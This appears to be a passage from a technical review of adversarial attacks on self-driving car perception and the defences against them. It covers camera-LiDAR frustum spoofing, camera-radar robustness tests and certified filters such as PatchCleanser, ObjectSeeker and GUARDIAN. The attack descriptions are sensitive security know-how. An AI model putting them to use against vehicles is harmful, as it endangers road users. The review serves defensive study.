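Requiring sensors to agree on a detection filters out phantom objects well, but it makes it easier for attackers to hide real objects and nearly doubles the number of pedestrians the car misses. Neither this rule nor accepting a detection from either sensor protects against both kinds of attack.

### The frustum attack

Fusion does stop simple phantoms. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) injected up to 200 LiDAR points into KITTI scenes without regard to the camera image. The attack success rate was generally below 5 percent against three of the four camera-LiDAR networks. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

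The team then designed an attack that keeps the two sensors in agreement. A point X metres to the side of a camera and Z metres ahead of it appears at

u = f·X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged, so every point along a line from the camera lands on the same pixel. The box that a detector draws around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum. If the attacker injects LiDAR points anywhere in that region, in front of the car or behind it, the camera still shows a car in the right direction and the cross-check passes.

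In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. The attack added 20 false points in a random pattern about 7 metres behind the car. The fusion network then detected the car at the false points and nothing at its true position.

Hallyburton and colleagues ran more than 75 million such attacks on seven networks, three of which used LiDAR alone. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false object. An attacker would have to find that combination, so this result is not an attack success rate. About 60 points gave nearly the same result. At 35 metres, attacks at a well-chosen distance also hid half of the real cars from every network except EPNet.

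On the road, the attacker's laser must be roughly in line with the target car, for example on the target itself, on another vehicle in the same lane or on a bridge. The team moved false points back and forth behind a real car, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target moving. They used an old LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16, so the attack should be much harder on newer sensors with random firing times or pulse fingerprints.

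According to Hallyburton and colleagues, none of the filters they considered stopped the attack. They ran CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and a redesigned detector. They did not run LIFE, a filter that compares camera and LiDAR data directly, but argued that it would fail too. They also found that an attacker can add false points behind a real car to make CARLO, which counts the points behind an object, delete the car. At 50 metres, this worked in at least 40 percent of attempts.

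A camera gives some information about distance, because distant cars look smaller. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away is 72 pixels wide in the image. At 32 metres, a car would have to be 2.3 metres wide to look the same, wider than almost any ordinary car. A size check might catch this shift of 7 metres, but a shift of 2 metres would imply a believable width of 1.9 metres. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022), a press release about the attack, suggests that cars may need 3D cameras or data from nearby vehicles. A stereo camera would measure the distance independently, though repeating patterns can cause errors.

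### Few attacks have been tested on fusion

In their 2025 survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with sensor fusion. Success rates from the other 55 are weak evidence of how those attacks would work on a car that also has a second sensor. For instance, the camera may still detect a car that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. But the lack of tests isn't evidence that fusion is safe, since the frustum attack worked only after its designers took the camera into account.

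Khan and colleagues found the same imbalance in their April 2026 survey of 48 studies, few of which involve attacks on fusion. They also found a lack of real-world tests, long-term evaluation and defences that check whether sensors agree. They warn that attackers can target the software that reconciles conflicting sensors. The FusionRipper attack showed that fused positioning has this problem too.

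### What a radar adds to a camera

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published tests of five camera-radar networks on nuScenes data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances across the image. The team altered one sensor at a time. It applied eight changes to the front camera's images: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens. It changed the radar's measured distances, added ghost points or removed real ones.

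The table compares each network's result under the strongest setting of each attack with its result on clean data. The camera column shows vertical motion blur. The figures are changes in mean average precision for the two detectors and changes in average distance error, where higher is worse, for the other three networks. RC-PDA appears twice in the camera tests, and the table uses the entry with the smaller error.

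| Network | Camera blurred | Radar distances 200% off | 70% of radar points removed | 50% ghost points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

Attacks on the camera did far more damage than attacks on the radar. According to the study, even the mildest vertical blur raised distance errors by 251 percent for Cam&mmWave, 104 percent for DORN and 48 percent for RC-PDA.

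The 25 percent drop in the detectors' scores may understate the damage. The scores levelled off at about the same value under most kinds of strong blur. The team altered only the front camera, so if the scores also cover the other cameras, the remaining detections may be mostly to the sides and rear. The detectors could then have missed nearly everything ahead of the car.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks relying mainly on the camera's dense images and using the sparse radar points as a supplement. Such detectors commonly look for objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one. This filters out radar ghosts, but if the camera misses a pedestrian, the software may also discard her radar echo.

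The radar results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The attacks added or removed points to lower overall performance, whereas a real attacker might arrange false points to look like a single real car. All the attacks were digital, and none altered both sensors at once.

Zhou and colleagues propose a network that continually estimates how reliable each sensor is, gives less weight to the less reliable one, and switches to the other if one becomes useless. If the sensors' readings conflict, the network could compare each with a prediction from earlier frames. This could show which sensor to trust, as long as the earlier frames were clean. If the attack had already affected the prediction, the filter might reject the accurate sensor. Zhou and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

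### Attacking two sensors at once

A cross-check between two sensors fails if both report the same false object. An attacker who targets each sensor separately must make both attacks succeed at the same time and place. If each succeeds in 80 percent of frames, independently of the other, both succeed in only 64 percent. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false LiDAR pulses, and report that it can create a convincing false object despite sensor fusion. The simulation was entirely digital, so it does not show that anyone could aim both beams accurately enough on a street.

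An attacker can avoid the timing problem by using a single physical object. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses a specially shaped object to evade the camera and the LiDAR together. The attacker optimises the object's shape against models of both detectors. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that this requires access to the car's perception software or a close copy. Khan and colleagues cite another attack in which objects interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once, so adding a third sensor may not protect the car.

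Sensors can also share a hidden weakness. A LiDAR sweep takes about a tenth of a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time, so the software uses position data to correct for the movement. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that forges satellite signals to distort this correction and therefore the point cloud. A filter that treated the LiDAR and the satellite receiver as independent would be wrong. The attack is hard to carry out, though, because Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the victim's LiDAR data.

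Researchers from Munich presented a simpler method, the Perspective-Shift Attack, in August 2026. The attacker sticks a special tape over a car's LiDAR or camera (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). One person could tape both sensors, since both can be reached from outside a parked car, but this might not defeat a cross-check because the two false readings would still have to match. Laskov describes tape on one sensor or the other, so his account does not show that an attacker can make the readings match. Inspecting the car before each trip could also reveal the tape, but inspections are harder to arrange for a private car than for a robotaxi that returns to a depot.

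### The dispute over camera-only cars

Waymo and Baidu combine cameras with LiDAR, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that radar and LiDAR make a car less safe because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict with those from the cameras. He also thinks cameras are precise enough that improving them is a better investment than combining them with other sensors.

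Part of this argument is sound. When only two sensors disagree, the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong, and a car that brakes at every disagreement will often brake unnecessarily. Each extra sensor also gives attackers another target, such as a LiDAR through which they can inject phantom objects. The camera-radar tests suggest that adding a radar may achieve little if the network still depends on the camera.

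But removing the radar only removes the conflict between the sensors. If glare hides a pedestrian from every camera, a camera-only car has no other sensor to contradict them, so it cannot correct the error and may not detect it. A car with radar can start to slow down while it gathers more readings, before it has determined which sensor is right. This causes some unnecessary braking, but dropping radar did not clearly solve that problem for Tesla. NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility, where cameras are weakest (EA26002), but it has not established that radar would have prevented them.

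How much a second sensor helps depends on how independent its failures are from those of the first. If a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a radar one in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both miss only one in 100,000. A carmaker gets that benefit only if the radar can trigger braking when the camera detects nothing. If the software discards radar echoes that match nothing in the image, the car still misses every obstacle that the camera misses. However, a radar that can trigger braking on its own can also cause false alarms, and an attacker could make the car brake by injecting false radar signals.

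Crash records are unlikely to settle the dispute soon, because camera-only cars and cars with several kinds of sensor also differ in their software, routes and level of human supervision. A difference in crash rates would therefore not show what the sensors contributed.

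## Filters with mathematical guarantees

Most of the success rates given so far come from tests against specific attacks, and a cleverer attacker may do better. A certified filter comes with a proof that it gives the right output for every attack within a stated limit, such as one square patch covering at most 2 percent of the image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the filter works.

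### What a certificate covers

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. A certified accuracy of 62 percent means that no attack within the limit can push accuracy on those images below 62 percent. Accuracy under real attacks may be higher, because a failed proof doesn't mean that a working attack exists.

The certificate does not cover attacks beyond the limit, such as a larger patch, an extra patch or a laser aimed at the lens. For patches, the proof usually also needs the image's correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have. A carmaker can know that the filter would withstand every permitted patch on 62 percent of test images, but the car cannot check whether the guarantee holds for the sign ahead.

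### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

The patch-removal filters described earlier try to find the patch, and they fail if they look in the wrong place. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid the search by covering every part of the image in turn. Their filter works with any image classifier, a model that gives a whole image one label:

1. Cover the image with each mask from a fixed set, one at a time, and run the classifier each time.
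2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place, add every mask from the set as a second one, and run the classifier again each time.
4. If all these two-mask answers agree, return that answer.
5. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose an image of a stop sign is a single row of six pixels, and the patch is at most two pixels wide. Three masks are enough: A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5 and C covers 4 to 6. The patch can be in five places, and in each of them it fits completely under at least one mask. In general, masks of width m placed s pixels apart can hide any patch up to width p if

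m ≥ p + s − 1

Now put the patch on pixels 3 and 4, and assume that the attacker controls the answer whenever any of it shows.

| Mask | Part of the patch still visible | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | pixel 4 | speed limit |
| B | none | stop |
| C | pixel 3 | speed limit |

The majority answer is wrong. The filter tests the dissenting answer, "stop", by keeping B in place and adding A, B and C in turn. The patch stays hidden each time, so all three answers are "stop", and the filter returns that answer.

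The attacker could instead try to change only A's answer to "speed limit", so that the false answer is the dissenting one. The filter then keeps A and adds the other masks in turn. Adding B hides the patch, and the answer becomes "stop". Because the two-mask answers disagree, the filter drops "speed limit" and returns the majority answer, "stop".

The proof has one condition: the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong answer then cannot get through at any step:

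- In step 2, the mask that hides the patch gives the right answer, so a unanimous answer must be right.
- In step 4, one of the added masks hides the patch, so a unanimous answer must again be right.
- In step 5, a wrong majority would mean that the right answer was among the dissenters. The mask that hides the patch would then have passed step 4, and the filter would already have returned its answer.

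The software certifies a test image by checking all pairs of masks on the clean image, without anyone having to design an attack. The usual 36 masks give 666 different combinations.

### Accuracy and run time

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on ImageNette, an easier set with ten. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a patch that the filtered classifier labels correctly. These are the results with their best classifier, a vision transformer, against one square patch anywhere in the image:

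| Photos | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 2% of pixels | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

Without the filter, the same classifier scored 84.8 percent on clean ImageNet photos, so the filter lowers its accuracy on them by about one percentage point. For a patch covering 2 percent of the image, the best earlier certified defence had a clean accuracy of 54.6 percent and a certified accuracy of 26 percent.

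The size limit matters more on a street than in a photo collection. PatchCleanser would suit a step that reads a sign after a detector has found and cropped it. In a tight crop of a sign 75 centimetres wide, a square covering 2 percent of the area is only about 11 centimetres across. The designer also has to set the maximum patch size in advance, and the proof fails if an attacker uses a larger patch. Overestimating the size is safer, and assuming four times the true area barely changed clean accuracy, although it lowered certified accuracy.

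Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet photos, it was 63.2 percent against one square covering 2 percent of the image, but 45.8 percent against two squares covering 1 percent each. Allowing any rectangle covering up to 1 percent lowered it from 68.2 to 49.8 percent.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image. With that delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h that would otherwise stop just short of an obstacle would hit it at about 41 km/h. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, which would reduce the impact speed to 14 km/h, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3 percent. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of a video's frames or spreading the masks over several graphics cards.

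A filter is easier to certify if it only has to raise an alarm. Minority Reports, an older masking defence, works this way, and in the same tests its certified detection rate was up to 74.3 percent for a 2 percent patch. However, an attacker can keep the alarm on by leaving a patch in view, which could stop a driverless car from getting any answer.

Later work has built on double masking. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* keeps PatchCleanser's procedure but changes the classifier's training. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results instead of the image, which avoids rerunning the early layers for every mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels and ranks PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label images.

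### ObjectSeeker and hidden objects

A car also needs to know where things are. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, certify that a patch cannot hide an object from a detector. Their filter doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, black out one side and run the detector on the other, then swap sides. This gives 120 masked images.
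3. Run the detector on the original image as well.
4. Delete a box from a masked image if more than 60 percent of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image, since both probably show the same object.
5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

If a patch hides a motorbike, some line usually has the whole patch on one side and enough of the motorbike on the other for the detector to recognise it. The attacker might try to get this box deleted in step 4 by creating a false box in the original image. But the false box would have to cover more than 60 percent of the good one, so it would still mark part of the motorbike. The proof therefore succeeds if, for every permitted patch position, a box from a patch-free half satisfies

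(0.6·|m| − |m outside the object|) / |object| > T

Here m is the box, the bars mean area, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. If m covers half of the object and nothing else, the left side is 0.3, so a box in the final output covers more than 30 percent of the object whatever the attacker does.

The table gives results for a square patch covering 1 percent of the pixels. The certified columns show the share of all objects that no such patch can hide. VOC is a public photo set like COCO.

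| Detector and photos | Precision, unfiltered | Precision, filtered | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch nearby | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

The filter barely affects precision on clean images. When neither defence has to guarantee the object's class, it certifies about two to six times as many objects as the only earlier defence of this kind. Its guarantee is weakest for patches on a stop sign or a pedestrian's clothing, where a street attacker would most like to put them.

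These certificates also use T = 0, so a box with the right label has to cover only some part of the object. The box may also be far too large, and software that estimates distance from box size could then get the distance wrong. The guarantee does not cover phantom objects, because the filter keeps every box that the detector draws on the original image.

Xiang and colleagues reduced the run time to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics cards and other optimisations. That is fast enough for a camera at 20 frames a second, but the earlier estimate for processing the 120 extra images on a single embedded computer was well over a second.

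### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies against small changes spread over any part of the image. The filter makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most common answer. A slight change to the image shifts the set of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote much. If the most common answer wins at least a share p of the votes, it stays the same for every change smaller than

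R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts the share p into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in all pixel values. A car could compute R on the road because the calculation doesn't require the correct label, but R measures only how stable the answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

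If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the guaranteed radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is already beyond the guarantee. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels that shifts every value by 0.5 has a distance of about 28. A change spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image stays within the radius only if it shifts each value by less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

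A larger σ increases the radius but hides more of the scene. The vote also takes many runs. To be 99.9 percent sure that p exceeds 0.99, the filter needs at least 688 noisy copies, or more if any of them gives a different answer.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A car can sometimes act safely without knowing exactly what is in front of it. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses this idea in a method called CARRL. The method starts with a network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to estimate each action's value, which is the future reward it should bring.

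CARRL doesn't repair the reading, so it is an input filter only in a loose sense. It replaces the single reading y with the range of states the reading could have come from, and picks

action = the a that maximises min Q(s, a), over all states s within ε of y

Q is the network's estimate of an action's value, and ε is the largest error that the designer allows for. Each measurement can have its own ε. Suppose a car has two choices:

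| Action | Value if the reading is right | Worst value in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −50 |
| Slow down | 7 | 5 |

An ordinary system assumes the reading is right and keeps its speed, because that scores 10 and slowing down scores 7. CARRL compares the worst-case scores and slows down, because 5 is more than −50. If the reading was right, CARRL scores 3 points less than the ordinary system. If these two cases were the only possible ones, slowing down would have the higher average score only when the worst case had a chance of more than about 5 percent. CARRL doesn't factor in that chance, so it slows down even if the worst case is extremely unlikely.

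Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so CARRL computes a limit that the value cannot fall below. It encloses the output of each unit in the network between two straight lines, then combines the lines layer by layer. If every measurement can be off by up to its own ε, the result is

lower limit = Γ + Σ Aᵢ·yᵢ − Σ εᵢ·|Aᵢ|

A and Γ come from the network's weights and the lines. The last term subtracts the most that errors in the readings could take away. The limit is never too high, but it is often too low, especially when ε is large, so CARRL is more cautious than necessary.

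The certificate gives an upper limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. In the example, if no action could be worth more than 10, slowing down is at most 5 points worse. This limit is in the network's own units and assumes that the network has learned the true values. It doesn't guarantee that there will be no collision.

### How CARRL performed

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation in which a robot moving at 1 metre a second had to get past another moving agent, such as a pedestrian, while an attacker falsified that agent's position. Allowing for a larger ε reduced collisions, and the average reward rose until ε reached about 0.1. Above about 0.2 the reward fell sharply, and at 2.0 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The simulation gave 1 point for reaching the goal and took away only 0.25 for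 a collision, so its reward does not reflect how serious a collision is on a street.

In a second task, a cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 200 time steps. An attack on the readings cut the average from 200 steps to 105, and CARRL brought it back to 200. CARRL also recovered points lost in the video game Pong when an attacker shifted the image of the ball by up to 7 pixels. Pong is weak evidence that the method scales to camera images, because the software tried every possible ball position instead of computing limits for the image.

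In the pedestrian test, computing an action took 1.85 milliseconds with CARRL and 0.3 without it, but the network had only two layers of 64 units. When ε was below 0.1, CARRL chose the same action as a slower method with tighter limits more than 99 percent of the time, so its looser limits had little effect on the choice of action in that range.

Choosing ε is harder on a road than in a test. For ordinary sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95 percent of readings. At 20 readings a second, about one reading a second would then be outside the guarantee. No data sheet lists how large an error an attack can cause, and the larger the error the designer allows for, the more often the car slows down or stops unnecessarily.

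*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes another driving method called CARRL. It retrains the driving network against a simulated attacker and is unrelated to the worst-case rule above.

### GUARDIAN and the safe set

CARRL relies on values that a network has learned, whereas *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), also from MIT, uses the vehicle's known physics to determine which commands are safe. The system does most of its computation before the vehicle moves. It uses reachability analysis to compute a safe set, which contains every state from which the vehicle can stay within its limits even under the worst permitted disturbance. The analysis gives each state x a score V(x), which is zero or higher inside the safe set and negative outside it.

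On the move, GUARDIAN repeats these steps:

1. Take the camera image and assume that an attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε.
2. Use neural-network verification, which encloses a network's output much as CARRL does, to find the lowest and highest state estimates that any such image could produce.
3. Widen this range by the estimator's largest ordinary error.
4. Check the planned command against every state in the range. If V stays at zero or above in the next step for all of them, pass the command.
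5. Otherwise, replace it with the command that has the best worst case.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle an estimated 20 metres away. Let V be the distance to the obstacle minus the 13.8 metres needed for braking. If the true distance is between 17 and 23 metres, the car can drive on for another 0.05-second cycle. It travels 0.7 metres in that time, which leaves V at 2.5 metres in the worst case. If the true distance is between 14 and 26 metres, V could fall to −0.5 metres, so the filter brakes now, even though the estimate is still 20 metres.

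The proof requires one control direction that is safe for every doubtful state in the range. Suppose a car might be too close to parked vans on its right or to oncoming traffic on its left, and the filter cannot determine which. Steering either way could be wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds. The vehicle must check while driving whether the range has grown this large.

### GUARDIAN's tests and the distance to a city street

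Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on three simulated systems.

The most realistic test used an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second, with a network that estimated its position from camera images. An attack that slightly altered the pixels steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the images. For about 3 metres, part of the range of possible positions was off the runway, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Each step took 32 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

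Another vehicle had to stay inside a 10-metre square, estimating its position from its distances to four landmarks. It left the square when using a standard safety filter that assumed the position estimate was correct, but stayed inside with GUARDIAN in all the runs shown. GUARDIAN was more cautious where the landmarks' layout made the estimate easier to falsify, and took about 4 milliseconds per step.

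The last test used a system that could only move along a line, and compared GUARDIAN with three other safety filters designed for uncertain readings. Two were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third let the system cross its safety limit.

These problems are much simpler than city driving. The aircraft's images had 128 pixels (8 × 16), while the network in the billboard experiment received 52,800 values. The aircraft was also alone on the runway. Reachability analysis usually divides every variable into steps and computes a score for each combination, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 steps per variable, the aircraft's position and heading (three variables) give 125,000 combinations. A car's position, heading and speed, together with one pedestrian's position and velocity, make eight variables and about 39 trillion combinations. The proof also covers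 only one control input, whereas a car both steers and brakes. However, Rober and colleagues were able to split the landmark problem into two separate ones.

The limit on the attack is just as restrictive. In the runway test, each pixel could change by up to 0.021, or about 5 of 256 levels if the values run from 0 to 1. A sticker or billboard changes the pixels it covers by far more. If ε were large enough to allow for a sticker anywhere in the image, the range of possible states would probably become too wide to be useful.

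Developers can also check a complete system before it drives. Waite, Robey and colleagues did this in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR on a square track. Shiny surfaces had deflected the laser beams and left false gaps in the readings, which earlier tests had linked to crashes. The team reports verifying that the car can navigate safely despite the gaps when a filter first cleans the readings. They call the gaps adversarial, although nobody designed them as an attack. To make the calculation manageable, they used only 21 of the LiDAR's 1,081 beams.

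## Alarm thresholds and the vehicle's response

An alarm means only that a sensor reading may be false, and correct readings will cause nearly all alarms. The vehicle must still respond to each one, and a response that suits a real attack can be dangerous when the reading was correct.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

A filter that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one in 10,000, a far lower rate than that of the LiDAR filters described earlier, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. At the same frame rate, ADoPT, which flagged 4.5 percent of clean sweeps, would raise 1,620 an hour.

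Nobody knows how often attackers will target cars on the road. If a car is attacked once per million hours of driving, the better filter raises 3.6 million false alarms over those hours, and about one alarm in 3.6 million is real. Even if attacks were a thousand times as common, only one alarm in 3,600 would be real. At the lower rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would produce 36,000 false alarms a day and be attacked once every 100 days. The disruption the filter causes therefore depends almost entirely on how the cars respond to false alarms.

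One remedy is for the car to respond only after three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is one in a trillion, and a car would respond to false alarms about once in 28 million hours. Real attacks would then outnumber these responses by 28 to 1.

Errors in successive frames are seldom independent, because whatever caused the first one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Low sun stays in the camera's view for seconds, and a badly mounted sensor stays that way until it is fixed. Checking extra frames would not correct an error caused by bad mounting. For example, Transport Canada lists a recall of 2023 Ford Escapes whose radar may have left the factory misaligned, so that the cruise control may detect an obstacle that isn't there and brake suddenly.

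Suppose the filter still rejects one clean frame in 10,000, but each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame. The alarms then come in bursts averaging ten frames, about one burst every 2.8 hours. Because 81 percent of the bursts last at least three frames, the rule only lengthens the interval to 3.4 hours.

The rule also delays the response by two frames, which here means 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h.

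### Setting the threshold by cost

Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to brake. Let q be the chance that a person is really in the car's path, H the harm of hitting her, and B the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

q·H > (1 − q)·B, which is the same as q > B / (B + H)

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the vehicle should brake when the chance that someone is in its path exceeds about 0.1 percent. When the detector reports a pedestrian and the filter flags a possible phantom, the filter should delete the detection only if the probability of a phantom is above 99.9 percent. When the detector reports a clear road and the filter flags a possible hidden person, a 0.1 percent chance that someone is there is enough to brake. The two cases need separate alarm thresholds, because a single threshold would be badly wrong for at least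 one of them.

A flag from an existing filter falls far short of 99.9 percent certainty that an object is a phantom. Shadow-Catcher flagged 94 percent of phantoms and 6.9 percent of real objects. If a detector reported 10,000 pedestrians and 100 were phantoms from any cause, including the detector's ordinary mistakes, the filter would flag 94 of the phantoms and 683 of the real people. A flagged pedestrian would therefore be real about seven times in eight. Even if four such filters made independent errors and all four flagged the same pedestrian, the chance that the pedestrian was real would be about 0.3 percent. That is more than the 0.1 percent that 99.9 percent certainty allows, so the car should still brake.

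The limit also depends on speed and traffic. The harm values below are invented. A value of 1 is the harm of one needless hard stop from 50 km/h with nobody close behind.

| Situation | Harm of hitting a person | Cost of needless braking | Brake if the chance of a person exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, nobody close behind | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 km/h, motorcyclist close behind | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
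| 10 km/h, nobody close behind | 20 | 0.2 | 1% |

At 10 km/h the car stops in about half a metre, so it can usually wait for another frame before braking. At higher speeds, both waiting and unnecessary braking become more dangerous, and which danger grows faster depends on who is following. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes a recall of 1,194 systems by Cruise, the robotaxi company, because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which is when unnecessary braking is most dangerous.

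A threshold of 0.1 percent would mean up to 999 needless stops for every justified one, which no passenger would tolerate. A milder response makes the rule easier to accept. If easing off the accelerator averts half the harm and is a hundredth as disruptive as a hard stop, it is worth doing at a chance of 0.002 percent. The vehicle can then reserve hard braking for stronger evidence.

### From a dropped frame to a phone call

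The vehicle has at least seven possible responses to a doubtful reading:

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the reading | A recent estimate to carry forward | A real object disappears |
| Use a repaired reading | Time to compute the repair | The repair omits or invents objects |
| Lower its weight | Other readings to blend it with | A steady error still shifts the estimate |
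| Switch to another sensor | A sensor that measures the same thing | The other sensor may be worse, or also under attack |
| Slow down | Room behind the car | A collision from behind |
| Stop | A safe place to stand | The car blocks the road or stays within the attacker's reach |
| Ask a remote operator | A radio link and several seconds | The car acts before the operator can |

Lowering the sensor's weight is the mildest of these responses. If a Kalman filter's prediction and the sensor are equally uncertain, the gain K is one half, and a reading that is 3 metres off shifts the estimate by 1.5 metres. If the alarm makes the software multiply the sensor's variance, R, by 100, the same reading shifts the estimate by about 3 centimetres. A sound reading that the input filter flags by mistake still contributes a little to the estimate.

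Remote operators are the scarcest resource, so the software has to resolve almost every alarm without them. If an operator took two minutes to clear each false alarm, at 3.6 an hour per car, one person could look after only eight cars.

### Passing doubt on to the steering

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a response that gets stronger as uncertainty increases. They used OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that keeps a car centered in its lane. The attack was a patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt to a driver and can make the car leave its lane within a second.

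OpenPilot's network outputs the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted path, and the planner averages the three using weights based on the network's confidence in each lane line. That confidence drops sharply near the patch. The drop is a useful warning, but the original planner responds by giving more weight to the predicted path, which the patch has also bent, and the car follows it out of the lane.

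The modified system combines the confidence in the left line, l, and in the right line, r, into one number:

c = l + r − l·r

If c is above a threshold, OpenPilot drives as usual. Otherwise the system does the following:

1. Look through the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds, and use the one with the highest confidence.
2. Estimate how uncertain each point on the lane lines is. Part of this comes from the network's own output. The rest comes from running the network 20 times with a random fifth of its units switched off and measuring how much the answers vary.
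3. Move each lane line inwards by its uncertainty, which leaves a narrower lane that closes to a point in the distance.
4. Compute a cautious path between the narrowed lines, with less weight on the more uncertain side.
5. Steer along (1 − c) · cautious path + c · original path.
6. Reduce the speed step by step, down to a set minimum.

When l and r are both 0.3, c is 0.51 and the two paths get about equal weight. When both are 0.1, c is 0.19 and the cautious path gets 81 percent of the weight. As the procedure is written, the car slows down only if the best of the seven frames is also below the threshold, so a very brief dip in confidence has almost no effect.

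Jiao and colleagues first tested both systems on recorded images from a straight highway at 72 km/h. The attack caused a sideways deviation of more than 1.5 metres with the original system, and the modified system cut the largest deviation by about 67 percent. They then tested 12 versions of the patch in a driving simulator at the same speed. The vehicle drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres with the original system, enough to leave the lane, and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one, a reduction of 55 to 91 percent.

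The team does not report how often the confidence drops on ordinary roads, where worn markings, shadows and real dirt are common. It might drop constantly on a city street with parked cars and junctions. However, a false alarm only slows the car somewhat and slightly changes its path within the lane, which is much less disruptive than a stop. GUARDIAN, the certified filter described earlier, also passes its uncertainty on to the controls, but unlike this system, it does so with a proof.

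### Recovering after an attack

Once a filter finds that a sensor is giving false readings, the vehicle must keep driving without it and later decide whether to use it again. Huisman (2025), in *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation*, describes a method for cars that follow each other closely and share data by radio. The car runs several versions of its controller, each using a different set of sensors. Without an attack, they all compute the same command, so a version that differs from the rest is suspect, and the car switches to a healthy one. When the attack ends, the software overwrites the compromised controller's memory with a healthy controller's. Without this reset, old errors would continue to affect the car after the readings were correct again. The method needs redundant sensors, which a car may not have for every quantity it measures.

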